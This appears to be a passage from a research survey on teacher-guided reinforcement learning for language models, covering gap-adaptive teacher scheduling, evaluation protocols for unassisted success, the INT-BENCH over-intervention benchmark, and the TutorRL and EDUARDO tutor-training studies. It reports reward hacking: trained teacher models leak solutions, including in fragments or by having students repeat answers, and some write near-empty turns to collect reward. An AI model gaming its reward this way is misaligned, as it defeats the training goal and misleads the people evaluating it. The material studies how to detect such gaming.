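A teacher can also hold a student back without acting for it. *Guide, Then Let Go* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with token-level supervision on the student's own attempts. The teacher is smaller than the student but has already trained on the task. It only scores what the student writes, so every success is unassisted.

In a preliminary experiment, several versions of a student from different stages of training were each trained for 15 more steps, with and without the teacher's scores. The scores helped more the further the student was behind the teacher, and did harm once the student was ahead.

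The resulting method, gap-adaptive teacher scheduling (GATS), gives the supervision a weight of

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(1-\frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\,0\Big)$$

$M_{S,t}$ is the student's average success rate over the last five updates, and $M_T$ is the teacher's average success rate over the last five updates of its own training. If the teacher's average is 60%, the weight is 0.75 when the student's average is 15% and 0.5 when it is 30%. When the student's average reaches 60%, the program permanently removes the teacher and continues with GRPO alone.

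The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, over five tests on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. ATOD is an earlier method that reduces supervision according to a preset schedule.

| Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Teacher | GRPO alone | Constant guidance | ATOD | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 and 14 | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
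| 3 and 7 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

With constant guidance, every student ended within two points of its teacher. The largest student scored 21 points lower than it did when trained without a teacher. Training held it to the teacher's level by continuing to reward it for resembling the teacher. This is not assisted reward hacking, since there were no assisted successes to exploit. Poor unassisted results after training with a teacher can therefore have a cause other than reliance on help.

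The comparison of schedules is less decisive. Averaged over three of the tests, GATS reached 69.7%. Linear schedules that ended guidance after 20, 40, 60 and 80 updates reached 68.3%, 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5% respectively. The dip at 40 is hard to explain except by chance. Huang, Xu and colleagues tested each trained student three times, which doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. So the results support ending guidance, and ending it early, more firmly than they support the GATS formula. The practical advantage of GATS is that nobody has to find the right number of updates by trial and error.

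The method also uses computation more efficiently than GRPO. With the computing time of 150 GRPO updates, including the time to train the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter student with the larger teacher reached a training success rate of 85% on household tasks and 46% on science experiments, compared with 72% and 28% for GRPO.

GATS can use the student's success rate in training to measure its ability only because the teacher never acts. If the teacher could take over, a student that succeeds alone 10% of the time and is rescued from 80% of its failures would score 0.82. The larger teacher's reference score on household tasks was 0.74, so the program would remove the teacher while the student still failed 90% of the time alone. Using the same rule with takeovers would require some attempts in which the teacher is not allowed to step in.

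## Tests of what the learner can do without the teacher

If the teacher can act during training, researchers have to measure separately how often the learner succeeds without help. A single test at the end can't show how much the learner could already do before training or what it learned to do only with help.

### A protocol for before, during and after training

Before training, researchers should test the student alone on the training problems and on a second set that training will never use. They should also write one hint for each problem, test the student with those hints, and keep the hints unchanged for later tests. Yu and colleagues could show that their hints had created little new dependence only because they had tested the student with and without hints before training.

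During training, the program should log each attempt's problem, its result and any help the teacher gave. Some attempts have to run without the teacher, including some at problems the student usually fails. If the teacher helps only after a failure, the assisted attempts are all at problems the student finds hard, and those problems get harder on average as the student improves. The assisted success rate can then fall even if the student uses hints just as well as before, so assisted and unassisted success rates are comparable only on the same problems.

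After training, the researchers should repeat the first tests, without help and with the fixed hints, on both sets of problems. They should also train a second student for the same computing time without a teacher, because ordinary practice might have been enough to raise unassisted success from, say, 20% to 30%.

Testing the student without help matters most when the teacher knows the answers. In *AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the student can consult three helpers during training: one checks its conclusions, one supplies knowledge and one solves parts of the problem. The knowledge helper can see the correct answer while it writes six short documents, so some training successes may depend on leaked answers. After training, the student is tested without any of the helpers.

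In a worked example, a program reports the success rate over all attempts, with and without help. The table's first row shows the start of training, and the other rows show three possible later results.

| | Attempts with help | Unassisted success | Assisted success | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Student improves only with help | 50% | 20% | 90% | 55% |
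| Teacher helps more often, student learns nothing | 80% | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| Student improves alone, teacher helps less | 10% | 30% | 50% | 32% |

In the second row, the pooled rate rises by 20 points while unassisted success stays flat, which is assisted reward hacking. In the third, the pooled rate rises although the student has not changed. The student gets better at working alone only in the last row, where the pooled rate is lower than at the start.

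A separate log of unassisted attempts can require only a small share of training. If a training step contains 256 attempts and a tenth of them run without the teacher, 20 steps provide about 500 unassisted attempts. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is then about 1.8 percentage points, treating the attempts as independent, which is precise enough to detect the rise to 30% in the last row. Intervention rates can't replace this log because they also depend on when the teacher intervenes. Hint reliance can't replace it either, because it compares the probabilities of texts and doesn't measure success.

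The final tests can also show that the student has failed to generalise. If its unassisted success rises on the trained problems but not on new ones, it has either memorised answers or learned methods that don't work on the new ones.

### What each measure misses

A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept a memorised one. Testing the learner on variants of its training problems can expose memorisation. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite mathematics problems with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. One original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. The variant replaces 85,085 with 34,034, which changes the answer to 50.

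Gemini then solved each variant in a fresh conversation, and the researchers kept the variant only if its answer matched the intended one. They also rejected variants that a test model solved much more or less often than the original. That model solved 29% of the originals and 28% of the variants on average, so a student that does much better on the originals after training has probably memorised answers. But a student that has memorised the steps for one type of problem will solve the variants too, so the test also needs problems of other types.

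**Average accuracy and pass@k** can rank two students in opposite orders. Suppose one student solves every problem 10% of the time, and another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average accuracy, 30% against 10%. But the first has the higher pass@16, because its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 16 attempts is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, while the second student's pass@16 is still 30%.

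Someone who will use the student's first answer needs to know the student's average accuracy. Pass@k is more useful for judging whether further training would find any successes to reinforce. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the Ling 2.0 language models, similarly argues that a starting model for reinforcement learning should be chosen for its potential rather than the typical performance that average scores show. A teacher can also improve one measure much more than the other, as POPE's guidance did with pass@16.

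**Choosing the checkpoint on the test set** makes a student look better than it is, a problem that also affects HiLL's results. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of where to branch a student's attempts during training, tested its students every 20 steps on three sets of mathematics problems. Its main results are scores on those same sets, at the checkpoint with the highest average. A run of 680 steps offers 34 checkpoints. If all 34 were equally good and each score contained independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about two points too high on average. Many of the gains claimed for teaching methods are no larger than that. (The study also gives its results under two other selection rules.)

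*SPG* (2025), which trains language models that write by filling in masked text, says that reporting the best checkpoint is common practice. As a check, *SPG* split each test set into random halves, chose the checkpoint on one half and reported accuracy on the other. Its method still outperformed the competing methods. Researchers can also fix the number of training steps in advance, or choose the checkpoint on a separate set of problems. When a teacher is involved, the checkpoint has to be chosen on unassisted attempts, because the one with the highest training reward may be the one that makes the best use of help.

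Scores also vary when the same model takes the same test again. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Olmo 3 team found a standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs of GPQA. If two students are tested once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Averaging ten runs for each student would reduce it to about 0.7. The Olmo team averaged ten runs to get stable scores on LiveCodeBench, a small set of programming problems.

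### Interrupting students who would have succeeded

A teacher can also do harm by helping when the student doesn't need it. Detecting this requires knowing what the student would have done alone, which the INT-BENCH benchmark measures directly. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the benchmark. The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters. In the baseline stage, it solves a problem alone and the program saves its reasoning.

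In the intervention stage, a teacher model that has the correct solution reads the student's saved reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it waits or interrupts with a message, and it may interrupt only once. The program cuts the reasoning off at that point and adds the message, and the student continues from there. In the generalisation stage, the student attempts a new problem that requires the same skill.

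The benchmark has 1,500 problems, 500 each in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Without a teacher, the student solved 70.4% of the mathematics problems, 45.2% of the code-debugging problems and 14.4% of the brain teasers. The table shows the percentage of attempts with a correct answer at baseline that each teacher interrupted.

| Teacher | Code debugging | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
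|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 13 | 26 |

Across all problems, the teachers interrupted 90% of attempts, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. When they instead saw the complete attempt and whether its answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the successful ones. The teachers could evidently leave a student alone when they knew it would succeed, but without that knowledge they rarely waited to see whether it would. Telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary made almost no difference on the debugging problems.

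People were more patient teachers than the models. Teo and colleagues had 25 participants teach under the first condition, on 30 of the brain teasers. The participants interrupted 37% of the attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 72% for the models, and typically waited until they had seen about three quarters of the reasoning. The models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, compared with 5.4% for the participants.

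In reinforcement learning, an unnecessary interruption would turn an unassisted success into an assisted one. The student would then lose a chance to earn reward for reasoning it will have to repeat alone. This may partly explain why NuRL's hints lowered accuracy when they came with every problem.

The interruptions raised immediate success by a net 20 percentage points. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. When the teachers knew the outcome in advance, the net gain was 30 points and only 1.2% of interruptions did harm.

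Part of that larger gain comes from selecting failures. A student that solves a problem half the time, and happened to fail at baseline, would succeed in half of its reruns even if the teacher's message were useless. Teachers that know the outcome interrupt mostly after such failures, so these chance improvements count toward their gain. In the first condition the teachers interrupted nearly every attempt, so good and bad luck roughly cancel. Letting the student continue from the same point without a message would show how much of the gain is luck. The same control would be useful in any training that gives help only after a failure.

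In another test, the student had to answer without further reasoning after the teacher's message. On code debugging, its net gain was 24 points, compared with 17 when it could keep reasoning. On brain teasers, the two gains were similar, at 27 and 30 points. The messages for these tasks probably contained so much of the solution that the student had little left to work out. But in mathematics, the student did better when it could keep reasoning.

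The benefit did not extend to later problems. Before attempting a new problem, the student saw either nothing, its own unassisted attempt at an earlier problem, or the earlier problem with the teacher's message and the revised answer. Compared with seeing nothing, the assisted example changed accuracy by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 on brain teasers. The unassisted example changed it by −1, −3 and +3. None of these changes was statistically significant.

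The test has only 100 pairs of problems in each subject, so it could easily miss a real effect of a few points. It also tests learning from an example in the prompt, because the student's parameters never change. Training on many assisted attempts could have a larger effect, in either direction. INT-BENCH's main contribution to the study of assisted reward hacking is the saved baseline, which makes it possible to see when help was unnecessary.

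### When the teacher is the one in training

Some researchers train a language model to teach and leave the student unchanged. The mismatch with the goal is then in the teacher's reward rather than the student's, because the teacher can earn reward when the student succeeds with help, even if the student becomes no more capable alone.

TutorRL, the method of Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trains a seven-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO. The teacher and an eight-billion-parameter Llama student discuss a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. The student then answers that same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. If $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct answers, the teacher's reward is

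$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}})$$

where $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every judge accepts the conversation as good teaching and 0 otherwise. The judges are prompts to another language model, which look for leaked answers and unhelpful replies.

The easiest way to raise $r_{\text{sol}}$ is to state the answer, so everything depends on the penalty $\lambda$. Suppose the student is right 95% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. If the judges catch a share $d$ of the conversations that give the answer away and accept all the others, telling still earns more as long as

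$$0.95 - d\lambda > 0.6$$

The penalty has to exceed 0.35 if the judges are perfect, and 0.7 if they catch only half the leaks. The right penalty therefore depends on the student, the teacher and the judges, and can change as the teacher trains.

The table shows results on 500 new problems. The gain is the difference between the student's success rate before the conversation and after it.

| Teacher | Gain (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution (%) |
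|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| $\lambda=1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| $\lambda=1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the gain and the share of leaked solutions. Teachers with little or no penalty also learned to give the answer away in fragments, with questions such as "2+3=?". Larger penalties generally reduced both leaks and gains, but the trend was uneven, so the differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

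Even the gain of 21.2 points is weak evidence of what the student could do alone, because the student could still see the teacher's explanations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a later test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

#### Hiding the teacher's words

EDUARDO, which Macina and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the student on a variant of the problem it discussed with the teacher. The student attempts the variant 16 times before any teaching, which gives the pre-test score, and another 16 times in the post-test. During the post-test, the program replaces everything the teacher wrote with "(hidden)", so the student sees only its own side of the conversation.

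The learning gain is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\dfrac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}}>p_{\text{pre}}\\[2mm] p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A rise from 25% to 40% counts as 0.20, because the student has closed a fifth of the distance to a perfect score, while a fall from 25% to 10% counts as −0.15. Treating rises and falls differently gives even a useless teacher a slightly positive score. If chance moves the student from 50% to 60% in one test and from 50% to 40% in another, the average gain is 0.05. At the data set's average success rate of 28%, with 16 attempts in each test, this bias is only about 0.01 to 0.02.

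The teacher also must not state anything false or give away the solution. Another language model checks for both, and a conversation that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2 regardless of how much the student learned. Otherwise, the reward is the learning gain, reduced if the teacher writes or reasons at excessive length.

Macina and colleagues took a teacher model with four billion parameters and removed one part of the design at a time. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the teacher model's reply to the one a human teacher gave in recorded lessons.

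| Training | Learning gain | Solution handed over (%) | Preferred to human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Without hiding the teacher's words | 0.24 | 13 | 65 |
| Post-test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |

The learning gain was nearly the same in every version, although the share of conversations that gave away the solution ranged from 13% to 61%. (The 13% is unreliable because many of that teacher's conversations had empty replies or were cut short.) When the learner is tested on a different problem and can't see the teacher's words, giving away the answer neither raises nor lowers the reward. Training therefore doesn't discourage the habit, and the checks are still necessary.

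Telling the student the answer can still work, partly because the student's own turns may contain what the teacher said. During development, some teachers stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the conversation after the teacher's turns were masked. Others wrote turns with almost no content and received reward for progress the student made by itself. Two of the models tested gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Comparing these gains with those of a student that worked on the first problem without a teacher, then took the same post-test, would show how much of the gain comes from teaching.

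Training raised the learning gain from the largest EDUARDO teacher, with 27 billion parameters, from 0.22 to 0.29 (95% intervals 0.18–0.25 and 0.25–0.32). The teacher gave away the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. Macina and colleagues also tested a TutorRL teacher under these conditions. Its gain was 0.13, no better than the 0.14 of the untrained model it came from, so the improvement that TutorRL measured with the conversation visible did not appear in the stricter test.

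The two studies' leak rates are hard to compare. The same untrained model gave away the solution in 29% of conversations in the TutorRL study and 93% in the EDUARDO study. The students, judges and instructions may all contribute to the difference, but it shows that a leak rate means little without its definition. In training, EDUARDO's judge also counts naming the key method before the student has tried anything as giving away the solution.

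During training, the new reward also led the largest teacher to drop a useful habit, assigning the student work to do alone. Such work helps over several problems, but each training conversation covers only one. To reward a teacher for gradually withdrawing help, training would have to track the student for longer. The ablation results come from one training run per version. The student's parameters also stayed fixed, so EDUARDO does not show how an improved teacher would affect a student that learns from reward.

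### Pupils who practised with an AI tutor

The gap between assisted and unassisted scores also appears in people. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for four mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem was similar to a practice problem.

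The control group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4 that resembled ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. It was instructed to give hints without giving the answer. The table shows scores out of 100, calculated from the control group's averages and the estimated effects in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

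| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with GPT Base did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. Neither group learned more than the pupils without AI, although practice scores alone would have ranked both above them. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

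Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it answered that question correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where it made more logical errors, its users scored lower during practice, but their exam results did not suffer significantly more. Copying answers without engaging with the problem therefore explains the exam results better than learning wrong methods from GPT Base.

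The experiment is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Practice counted towards the final grade in all three groups, so the researchers did not vary the reward for assisted success, and no algorithm adjusted the pupils in response to that reward. A pupil can also copy an answer without trying the problem and learn nothing. A language model in training cannot choose whether to learn, because the training program updates its parameters.
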